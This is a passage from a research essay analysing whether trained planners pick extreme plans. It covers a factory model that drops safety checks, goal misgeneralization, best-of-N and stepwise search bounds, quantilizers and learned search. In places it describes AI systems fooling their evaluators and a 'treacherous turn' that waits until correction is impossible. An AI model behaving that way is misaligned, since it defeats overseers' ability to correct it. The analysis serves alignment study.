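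If the starting values are spread symmetrically around zero, w₃ is negative in half of all training runs. Those networks choose (1, 1, 0), a plan worth 1.8 that runs the factory at full output with no safety checks. Their training loss is as low as that of networks that choose (1, 1, 1), and they predict people's preferences equally well between any two new plans that both include every check.

Many neighboring weights produce the bad plan. A network with weights (1, 0.8, −0.3) still chooses it after any change of less than 0.3 to each weight. Networks that choose (1, 1, 0) fill half of the basin, if we measure its volume by the chance that training starts there. The volume premise is therefore true in this example and predicts the bad plan half the time. The odds get worse if more quantities never vary in training. If there were ten, and people wanted all of them at 1, only one network in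 1,024 would get every sign right.

A different kind of network could copy the best plans in the training data. It would output (1, 1, 1), because its training data contains no other setting for the safety checks. That plan is also a corner of the cube, so being a corner does not make a plan bad. The plan (1, 1, 0) is bad because it goes to an extreme on a quantity that people care about and that the training data did not cover.

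Weight decay only partly weakens the example. If it shrinks w₃ by 1% at every step, w₃ approaches zero but never changes sign, and a planner that maximizes exactly would skip all the checks even at w₃ = −0.000001. But when w₃ is that small, any other consideration can determine which plan is chosen. A small penalty for departing from normal practice would return the planner to (1, 1, 1). A second stage that breaks near-ties in favour of the cheaper plan would instead lead it to skip the checks, because safety checks cost money. In that case, the harm would come from the single maximizing stage that Yudkowsky describes.

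More varied training data would help much more. Suppose w₃ starts at −0.3, the learning rate is 0.1, and people compare plans that are identical except that one includes all the checks and the other none. If they always choose the plan with checks, six comparisons are enough to make w₃ positive. These comparisons also give the loss some curvature along w₃, so the safer minimum is the sharper one. In a related result, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a tighter boundary between classes in artificial classification tasks could increase sharpness even when the network generalized perfectly. This remedy requires somebody to think of varying the safety checks.

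The network chooses corners of the cube because its score is linear. If it scored safety checks as −(x₃ − c)², for some learned c between 0 and 1, it would choose x₃ = c. With c = 0.5 the plan would be worth 4.3, which is bad but less extreme. Many things have diminishing returns, so learned scores may well peak inside the cube more often than the example suggests. But the network cannot learn where the peak should be from training plans that all have x₃ = 1.

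### Goodhart's law in plan space

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimize it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a more general version of the same geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later times counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

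Here t is time and γ is a number below 1. The policy's expected reward is η·R, where R lists the reward for each action in each state. This is a linear function, like the planner's score. The possible values of η form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. So for any reward, some best policy is at a corner. The cube is the polytope for a problem with three equally common states and two actions in each, provided that the actions don't affect which state comes next.

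We can see how Goodhart's law arises by following an optimizer through the cube. It starts at the centre and always moves in the direction that raises the learned score fastest. The learned weights are (1, 0.8, −0.3) and the true values are (1, 0.8, 5), so the angle between them is 88.8 degrees. Because this is less than 90 degrees, the first moves improve both the learned score and the true score.

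| Point on the path | Plan | Learned score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of the cube | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 3.40 |
| Path reaches x₁ = 1 | (1, 0.9, 0.35) | 1.62 | 3.47 |
| Path reaches x₂ = 1 | (1, 1, 0.31) | 1.71 | 3.36 |
| Path reaches x₃ = 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The learned score rises along the whole path, but the true value peaks when the path reaches x₁ = 1. The optimizer can't increase x₁ beyond that, so it turns and moves along that boundary, where the loss of safety checks outweighs the extra output. Karwowski and colleagues show that this can happen in general. The path turns each time it meets a face of the polytope, which happens more often when the optimizer pushes harder, and each turn may lead in a direction that lowers the true reward.

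Their account also explains why the optimum can change suddenly. As the learned reward rotates away from the true one, the best policy stays at the same corner until the angle passes a critical value, then jumps to another corner. In the cube, moving w₃ from 0.01 to −0.01 cuts the true value of the chosen plan from 6.8 to 1.8 without changing the training loss. These walls and corners are in the space of plans, and they do not affect a network's loss landscape if the training data never vary x₃.

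Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the effect is in small grid worlds, tree-shaped problems and randomly generated ones. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and optimized blends of the two. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. There was no such drop in the rest, although some of those blends were very close to the true reward. The experiments used policies solved for directly, without neural networks, so they show what happens when a flawed reward is optimized harder, but not how hard a trained network would optimize it.

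The paper also gives a rule for stopping early. The optimizer halts once the learned reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the size of the learned reward, where θ is the largest angle people think could separate the learned reward from the true one. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the cube, the optimizer would stop at x₁ = 1, with a plan worth 3.47 out of a possible 6.8. The guarantee no longer holds if people guess too small an angle.

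### New options for the same weights

The punishment premise is that developers will catch a system in "deletion valley", partway to a catastrophic strategy. The factory planner never passes through this valley because it doesn't control the safety checks during training, so nobody sees it skip one. It produces the bad plan when the owners put it in charge of the checks, without any change to its weights.

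An Alignment Forum entry, *context disaster*, calls this a context change problem. Let U be the AI's goal and V people's true values, measured so that V = 0 if nobody ever runs the AI. Suppose that π₁ is the policy that does best on U among the few options the AI has in development, and π₂ the one that does best on U among the many options it has later. The problem occurs if

V(π₁) > 0 > V(π₂)

The entry illustrates this with the goal of producing smiles, as in Yudkowsky's exchange with Hibbard. At first the AI can make people smile only by doing its work well. As it becomes more capable, it pursues the same goal through tickling, then heroin and finally the molecular smiley faces. The entry describes edge instantiation as a special case, in which the most extreme values of a function tend to lie at a corner of the space of inputs. Developers who block the bad corners they can see in a small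 space of options will tend to miss the ones that appear when the space gains dimensions.

New options can come from the surroundings or from the AI's own thinking. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot seems to work well. Later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. They also describe a system that could reach its goal by a simple strategy that people like or a complicated one that they don't. It behaves well until it has run long enough to think of the complicated strategy, which can happen even if its environment stays the same.

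The philosopher John Danaher described the obvious objection that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. *Context disaster* answers with an analogy to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about further draws from it, but not about draws from a second barrel. The entry accepts that the first barrel can still be informative if the two are similar, but argues that an AI with many more options is different in ways that make trouble foreseeable.

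This answers the punishment premise only in part. If the factory planner drops the safety checks on Monday, a manager may notice on Tuesday and provide the six comparisons that correct it. Punishment would then have worked, though later than the developers hoped. Context change is a serious problem when the first extreme plan does irreversible damage, or when the system foresees the correction and waits until nobody can make it. The entry treats deliberate waiting as a separate problem, the "treacherous turn", because it requires a system that understands its overseers. The paint-factory essayist could also reply that training will have taught the planner a general rule against endangering people. That would amount to a positive w₃ learned from other situations, which the geometry does not rule out.

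### What flatness guarantees cover

One might hope that flatness itself would carry good behaviour over to new situations. Some theorems do connect the two, but they contain a term for how different the new situations are. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, prove a bound for a network with weights θ that trains on data from one source, D, and then meets data from another, T. With a single training source it reads

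error on T < worst training loss within distance γ of θ + ½ Div(D, T) + sampling term

Flatness reduces the first term, and more training data reduces the sampling term. Neither flatness nor more data from D reduces Div(D, T), which is twice the largest difference between an event's probability under D and its probability under T.

If the new data never overlap with the training data, Div(D, T) reaches its maximum of 2 and the middle term alone equals 1. The theorem already assumes that the error can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless. This happens in the factory because in training people never compare two plans that differ in their safety checks, and those are the comparisons that matter once the planner controls the checks.

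Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, get a more favourable result for small changes in the inputs. They divide the space of possible inputs into K cells and measure the distance between how the training data and the new data are distributed across them. If inputs shift only within their cells, this distance is zero and the penalty disappears. They also prove that flatness limits how much the loss varies within a cell, for a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed. But if the new data fall entirely in cells that had no training data, the distance term is twice the largest possible loss, so this bound is useless too.

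These are limits on what theorists have proved, and flat minima might do better in practice. The best evidence that they do comes from image classifiers. Cha and colleagues reached flatter minima by averaging the weights from every step over a long stretch of training. They used five benchmarks where the test images differ from the training images in source or style, such as sketches when the training images were photographs, paintings and cartoons. Average accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 65.3% for the best earlier methods. A later study, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), looked mostly at transformers, the type of network behind language models, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data unlike the training data.

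Even the favourable result has little bearing on the factory planner. Cha and colleagues assume for their proofs that the correct answers follow the same rule in every style, so the correct label for a sketch of a dog is still "dog". Their classifier therefore has to recognize something familiar in a new form, while the planner has to estimate the value of something that never varied in its training data. A flat minimum does not supply that information.

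### Experiments on goals that training left open

Researchers have trained many agents in ways that left open which goal they should pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presents the early demonstrations. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment remains competent but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

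Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They then made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing next to the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

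In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

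As in the factory example, training rewarded the right thing, the agents did well on it, and their behaviour in training fitted more than one goal. These results are weaker evidence about extreme plans, though. Running past a coin is not an extreme mistake, and an agent could do it by following a rule such as "move right" without comparing any plans. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization does not require mesa-optimization, which their experiments do not demonstrate.

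The same experiments show how much varied data can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the CoinRun experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Varying the position helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues had always put the cheese in the top right corner. When they let it appear in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

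Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much variation is enough. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there reduces the agent's reward, and α is the share of such levels in training. If the reward for each level ranges from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at that agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on the network's inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

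They then trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied α from 0.001% to 10%. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where a mouse had to tell cheese from the dish that usually held it, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a method that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and trains on those more often. The more advanced versions worked with far fewer distinguishing levels. The best one succeeded at every nonzero share of these levels that they tested, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which developers would not have for most real tasks. With no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if it could create them by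 editing other levels. The factory example has the same problem, because somebody or something has to produce a plan without safety checks before training can reject it.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is directly relevant to the assumption that w₃ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Some agents had one target, and others had two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, half of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. They ran each pair 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first.

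The agents had largely consistent preferences between these objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the same formula for preferences as the factory planner. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This supports one part of the case for extreme plans, because it shows that training can leave an agent with a fairly coherent ranking of options it has never faced.

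The rankings did follow patterns, however. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested had gone by colour. Agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first stage of training after they finished the second, and reversing the two stages could change their final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model of each agent's training history. An actual network's equivalent of w₃ would therefore probably depend on which features the network learns easily and what it learned earlier. That could make a bad sign more or less likely than one in two, but it may also let developers predict the sign before they give the network control over the safety checks.

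## The case that a planning network need not pick an extreme plan

The factory planner compares every plan in the cube and picks the one with the highest score. Some researchers accept that a network with ordinary weights could do this but doubt that a capable one would. In their view, learned planning mostly means generating a few promising plans and choosing among them, so the chosen plan need not be the highest-scoring one in the cube.

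### Turner on searching for the highest-rated plan

Turner criticizes a design, found in several proposals for safe AI, in which one part of the system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. The designers train the actor to find the plan that the grader scores highest. Suppose they want diamonds, and the score is the number of diamonds that a group of people would expect from a plan after studying it for a very long time. Because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length and people make mistakes, some plans will score extremely high by confusing these people, whether or not the plans yield any diamonds. Training rewards the actor for finding such plans. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

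He agrees with Yudkowsky about where maximizing leads, but disagrees about whether intelligent agents have to maximize. He gives the example of a schoolboy whose mother wants him to work hard. If the boy cared above all about her rating of his behaviour, he would look for ways to fool her. Suppose he cares about working hard instead. He notices that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in maths class, so he finds an excuse to walk away. He has predicted consequences and chosen a plan without searching for the one he would rate as most hard-working.

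Turner also thinks that searching over all plans wastes effort, because the agent uses computation to find plans that fool its own evaluator and then has to use more to protect the evaluator from them. Another researcher adds that an agent able to think about its own methods would predict that generating every plan and taking the top-rated one returns a plan that fools it. The agent would therefore choose a method that serves its goals better.

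None of this makes the agent safe, and Turner says an agent with bad values could still kill people. He accepts that maximization can be fairly harmless when there are few possible actions, or when the score is 1 for a single plan that people have written out in full and 0 for everything else. His argument is about plans that people could not have specified themselves.

### Errors among the plans that an agent considers

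Critics replied that capable agents do generate and compare plans, and that this is enough to cause trouble. One described an agent with a learned world model, a network that proposes actions, and a value network that scores the predicted results. Suppose training rewarded this agent for earning money, and its value network, which was never trained on counterfeit money, scores it as highly as real money. If the agent can come up with a plan to open a print shop, it can also come up with one to print banknotes. It will print them if that plan scores higher, even if it has no desire to fool its evaluator.

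An agent that picks the top-rated plan from even a few options tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the agent's estimate of each is off by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of three plans is overrated by 0.85 on average, and the top-rated of 1,000 by 3.24. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It grows slowly with the number of plans here because very large errors are rare on a bell curve. It could grow much faster if a few plans were wildly overrated.

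Turner's defenders asked why the agent would think of counterfeiting, since training strengthened the habits of thought that led to reward and counterfeiting was never among them. The critic answered that an agent with limited time will overlook many plans, but would overlook exactly the bad ones only by luck. Another researcher pointed out that people plan in roughly the way Turner describes and still invent cults and crazy ideologies. Turner accepted that such an agent might come across a bad plan, but asked how large the risk is, and said that he usually considers at most three plans.

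The critics seem right that any comparison of plans favours overrated ones, whatever the agent cares about. But Turner is right to ask how much damage this does, since that depends on how many plans the agent compares and how readily it thinks of the bad ones.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The plans a network considers depend on what it has learned. Beren Millidge, who argued that SGD ends in flat regions because they fill so much of weight space, distinguishes direct from amortized optimizers in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*. A direct optimizer works out the best action for the present situation, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer has learned a fixed mapping from situations to good actions, and at runtime it only applies that mapping. It is called amortized because the heavy computation done in training is spread over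 many later uses, each of which needs little computation.

Millidge presents the two objectives in terms of statistical inference. For an agent that chooses actions, they become:

Direct: a(s) = argmax_a U(s, a)

Amortized: φ* = argmin_φ E_D[ℓ(a*, f_φ(s))], and then a(s) = f_φ*(s)

Here s is the situation and U(s, a) is the score of action a in it. D is a dataset of situations, each paired with a good action a*. The network f_φ has weights φ, and ℓ measures how far its action is from the good one. The direct optimizer maximizes U over actions while it runs. The amortized approach optimizes over weights only during training and does not use U at runtime. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) also distinguishes models by whether they access the objective. A fully amortized model never does, while a semi-amortized one uses some information about it.

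With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the action with the highest U, however little it resembles anything the system did before. More computation only makes an amortized optimizer better at predicting which solutions its dataset would contain. Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to stay near their past behaviour in new situations, and suggests that more computation could even make them safer if harmful actions are rare in the data. For example, if someone asked a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI, perfect prediction would produce what people today might write if they tried to imagine that textbook, because the data contains no real one.

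The CoinRun agent fits this prediction, since it kept running to the right after the coin had moved. However, behaviour can be close to past behaviour on one measure and far from it on another. If an agent that usually orders 10 kilograms of a chemical adds three zeros to the number, its output has barely changed as text, but the order is a thousand times larger. Millidge also hopes that scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls with more data and computation, will let developers predict behaviour in new situations. Those laws mostly describe average error on data like the training data, so they may not help much with rare situations.

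Millidge doesn't expect future systems to be purely amortized. AlphaGo and EfficientZero already combine a learned mapping, which suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is, with a direct search that compares the options. People seem to do something similar. They act on habit when a task is familiar or when they are multitasking, and they plan deliberately when a problem is new and they have the energy. Millidge thinks the most likely form of advanced AI is a hybrid that is mostly amortized, but is "highly uncertain" about this.

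Millidge also concedes that a direct optimizer might form unnoticed inside a network that seems to be amortized. For some problems, the best way to predict the solution is to solve the problem, so training on solutions could produce a network that solves it. Developers would then overestimate the network's safety. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a reader's summary of the post, remarks that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. Inside a trained network, the two terms mean much the same thing. Millidge thought that a fixed number of layers makes powerful search difficult within one forward pass, but noted that a language model can pass information from one forward pass to the next.

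This concession weakens the prediction considerably. U is missing from the amortized formula because of how the developers train the network, but that does not determine what f_φ computes. A network could fit its dataset by learning its own version of U and maximizing it.

There may also be economic reasons to build systems that don't maximize. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following an enormous number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". Such a robot has no tendency to find strange ways to tidy the house. If maximizers cause costly side effects, Grace expects buyers to prefer less single-minded systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably. She accepts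 that the market may still favour more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers. One of Turner's critics predicts instead that an AI which maximizes would outcompete one that doesn't, but neither side offers measurements.

### Choosing the best of N complete plans

We can put numbers on Turner's question for a hybrid that suggests plans out of habit and then picks the one it scores highest. The proposal distribution gives the probability that the planner's learned habits bring each candidate plan up for consideration. Suppose that it gives extreme plans a total probability of p, and that the planner draws N complete plans from it independently. We can also assume the worst about the evaluator, that it prefers an extreme plan to any other. The planner then picks an extreme plan whenever at least one of the N is extreme:

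P(picks an extreme plan) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

If N = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁹, the probability is at most 10⁻⁶. The bound holds however wrong the evaluator is, because the planner can't choose a plan that was never generated.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of every outcome when a language model draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If no two answers have the same reward, the chance of ending with answer y is

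F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference between F(y) and F⁻(y) is the probability of drawing y itself. It follows that taking the best of n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was.

The same factor limits how much the evaluator's errors matter. Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on plans drawn from the proposal distribution. No plan becomes more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the chosen plan is at most Nε², and its square root is at most ε√N. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.01 can grow to 0.1 with 100 samples and to 1, the whole scale, with 10,000. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for some problems the loss grows at about this rate. A second source of loss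 shrinks as N increases, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good plan. The best N balances these two losses, and it depends on facts about the evaluator that developers usually don't know.

The bound partly supports Turner and Millidge. If a network's habits make extreme plans rare enough, it can use a badly flawed evaluator to compare a thousand plans and still almost never choose an extreme one. One of Turner's defenders made a similar point about images. Suppose we draw 10,000 images from a generator trained on faces and keep the five that an easily fooled face detector rates highest. The defender bet that all five would still show faces, because the generator hardly ever produces the odd patterns that fool the detector.

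The other side can answer that nobody has shown p to be small. A plan can be extreme and still easy to think of. "Skip the safety checks" is short and obvious, and so is "never operate" in Belrose and Pope's example of the hospital planner. If such a plan has a 1% chance of coming up in each sample, 1,000 samples will almost certainly include it. Whoever runs the system can also raise N without changing the weights. With a billion samples, even a plan with p = 10⁻⁹ has a 63% chance of coming up at least once.

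Training the network on its own best plans also changes p. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2, a language model from Meta, learned partly from best-of-n answers. If a network learned to imitate its selected plans exactly and developers repeated the process r times, the bound would rise to Nʳp. With N = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁹, it reaches 1 after three rounds. Millidge's amortized system would still stay near its past behaviour, but the repeated training would have changed that behaviour.

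### Search that chooses one step at a time

Most planners build plans step by step instead of writing out complete plans and comparing them at the end. A chess program, for example, considers a few moves, then a few replies to each, and drops unpromising lines along the way. Searching this way makes the bound much weaker.

Suppose that a plan has T steps, and that at each step the planner draws k options from its proposal distribution and keeps one. Given the steps already taken, it keeps any particular option with at most k times the probability of drawing it once. These factors multiply over the T steps, so

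P(picks an extreme plan) ≤ kᵀp

With four options at each of 20 steps, kᵀ is 4²⁰, or about 10¹². If p = 10⁻⁹, the bound is roughly 1,000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out, even though the planner has looked at only 80 options.

The extreme plan can be likely, as a simple case shows, although an uninformative bound doesn't establish that it is. Suppose there is one extreme plan with 20 steps, and the planner would take each step by habit with a probability of 35.5%, given the steps before. The chance of drawing the complete plan is 0.355²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that the evaluator ranks the extreme step above the alternatives whenever it comes up.

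| Method | Steps generated | Chance of the extreme plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw one plan | 20 | 1 in a billion |
| Best of 4 complete plans | 80 | 4 in a billion |
| Best of 8 complete plans | 160 | 8 in a billion |
| Best of 4 options at each step | 80 | 2.2% |
| Best of 8 options at each step | 160 | 54% |

For the same amount of generated text, choosing at every step makes the extreme plan millions of times more likely, because none of its steps is unusual and the planner never needs to come up with the whole plan at once.

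Two conditions have to hold for this to happen. First, the evaluator must favour the extreme plan's steps from early on, as in the widget factory, where the score guides the search all the way to zero inspection. If the early steps score no better than the alternatives, the scores can't guide the search towards the plan. Second, the plan's rarity must be spread over many steps, because stepwise search can combine ordinary steps into a strange plan but can't supply a step that the network almost never proposes. If one step has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the others are certain, considering four options per step raises the chance of the plan to only 4 in a billion.

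Image generation shows the same effect. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. *CoDe* (2025) describes a method that pauses after each block of steps, draws N continuations and keeps the best. Its departure from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, satisfies

KL ≤ (log N − (N − 1)/N) × (number of selections)

The KL divergence is the average, over the method's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the method makes each output than the original model did. A limit that grows in proportion to the number of selections therefore allows these ratios to grow exponentially. Twenty selections, each from four options, give a limit of 12.7. A single selection from about 900,000 finished pictures has the same limit. These are upper limits, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the true divergence can be far below the value given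 by the single-selection formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact. They also report that selecting block by block generally matches ordinary best-of-n while using about a tenth as many samples.

One of Turner's critics had anticipated this problem in the discussion of face pictures, noting that choosing one image out of 10,000 is fairly weak selection, but that a planner can select many times. Turner's side can still reply that the network's habits control every step, and that a sensible agent would stop when a line of thought began to look bizarre. But this is a claim about what the network has learned, and a small number of options no longer guarantees it.

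### Limited optimization as a remedy

If the danger comes from selecting too hard, developers could build systems that select less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents one such design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Taylor's motivating example is an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution D over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions people have taken themselves. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top share q:

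Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top share q of D, and 0 otherwise

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random from the highest-scoring tenth of human actions. With q = 1 it only imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. For q = 0.001 that limit is 1,000 times, the same as for picking the best of 1,000 samples. The average harm is also at most 1/q times the average harm under D, however badly the score reflects what people want.

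Unlike the limit for best-of-N, this one does not loosen when the system gets more computation. As before, though, it becomes weak if the system applies it one step at a time. A quantilizer that takes the top tenth at each of 20 steps can make a plan up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under D, so the guarantee is useful only if D covers complete plans. The limit also applies to good plans. If an excellent plan has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under D, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will choose it with a probability of at most one in a million. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a newsletter article for Forethought, a research organization.

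Huang and colleagues propose a related method for language models. It gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where π_ref is the original model, r̂ is the imperfect reward, and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the cutoff. The constant β sets how cautious the method is, and it keeps the increase for any answer below a fixed limit however many samples the system draws. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case guarantee doesn't deteriorate with more computation. Choosing the best β still requires knowing how accurate the reward is.

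An older idea is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that scores above a threshold. Yudkowsky objects that a threshold rules out plans that do too little but not plans that do too much, such as flooding the workplace. A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the job, since that plan may score above the threshold. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* responds to concern about such objectives by looking for agents that use no utility function at all, whereas quantilizers still rank actions by one.

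How serious Yudkowsky's objection is depends on where the satisficer gets its plans. Suppose it draws them from a proposal distribution until one passes. If a share p of proposals are extreme, and a share r pass, including all the extreme ones, it picks an extreme plan with probability p/r, so it behaves like a quantilizer with q = r. If half of all proposals would fill the cauldron with 99.9% certainty, the risk is only 2p. But if the owner raises the threshold to 99.99%, which only plans with refilling machines can reach, every plan that passes is extreme and the satisficer is no safer than a maximizer. The same happens at the lower threshold if an earlier maximizing stage gives the satisficer an extreme plan first.

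## Whether training in broad basins favours search

Stepwise planners are dangerous, and remedies such as quantilizers are useful, only if networks search for plans. Some researchers expect training to produce learned search because training favours large basins, a claim the reachability argument also relies on. Critics reply that search uses computation that a trained network can't spare.

### The compression argument

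Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favours compressed policies, and that storing a search procedure is a good way to compress a policy. Their example is a network that has to solve a long, complicated maze. It could store every turn, which takes more information for a longer route, or it could store a general maze-solving procedure, whose description stays the same length. Suppose the route passes 10,000 two-way junctions and the procedure takes 2,000 bits to describe. Storing the turns can take 10,000 bits, so training that favours short descriptions would produce the procedure, even if the network only ever had to solve this one maze. Storing a search procedure has no such advantage in tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

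They also offered a toy model in which varied environments favour search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training settles on a network that does x bits of optimization at runtime, where

x = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

N is the number of situations that each need their own policy. P is the total optimization that training supplies, and f(x) is the part of P needed to build a network that can do x bits of optimization by itself. Training has to spread the remaining P − f(x) over all N situations, whereas the network can apply all x bits to the situation it is in.

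Suppose that f(x) = 100x² and that P is large. The best x is then N/200. With 1,000 situations, the network does 5 bits of optimization, equivalent to picking the best of 32 options. With 4,000 situations, it does 20 bits, equivalent to picking the best of about a million. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, and note that a network's limited computation caps x. If the network has time to compare only 32 options, x stays at 5 however varied the environment becomes.

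### Wentworth on general-purpose search

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, suggests that many people doubt the argument because they picture search as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. He agrees that this method is usually too inefficient for training to favour. He defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs, as something that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

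People rarely plan by listing complete plans. Someone who needs groceries might start with their calendar, because free time is harder to find than a shop. They pick a free slot, then remember that frozen food has to go straight home, so they move the trip to the end of the day and choose a shop on the way home. Wentworth calls this method problem relaxation. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide while adding the other constraints back.

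Relaxation can generate heuristics, or rules of thumb, for many kinds of problem. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line. A search of the real maze can use the length of that line as a guide and first explore the paths that end closest to the exit. The standard route-finding algorithm A* uses such heuristics. Wentworth observes that these heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with road trips between most pairs of cities, and "find a free slot first" works for meetings and holidays as well as groceries.

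A general-purpose search is also retargetable, meaning that the same procedure will pursue a different goal if given one as input. This is useful even to a system with a single final goal, because one procedure can solve both the whole problem and its parts. For example, a route-finder planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle can first run itself with Sacramento as the destination. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that agents often meet problems unlike any they have seen, so general planning directly improves their performance as well as making them more compact. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

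Planning by relaxation prevents edge instantiation only if the planner puts back every constraint that matters. The factory planner in the earlier example never learned that safety checks matter.

### The volume premise turned around

Wentworth argues that training is more likely to find a policy that needs fewer weights, because more weights are free to vary and the policy therefore fills more of weight space. Suppose that each weight a policy uses has to stay within an interval 1% as wide as its starting range, and that unused weights can take any value in their range. A policy that uses k weights then fills a fraction 10^(−2k) of the space. If a search needs 1,000 weights and an equally good collection of memorized responses needs 1,500, the search would fill 10^1000 times as much of the space.

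This means the volume premise of the reachability argument counts against its conclusion. If training ends where volume is large, and compact policies have the largest volume, then training should favour search whenever search is the most compact way to do a task well. The broad basin that was supposed to keep a network away from extreme solutions could contain a planner. Anyone who accepts the premise but rejects this result has to argue that searches are not compact inside real networks.

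### What search costs at runtime

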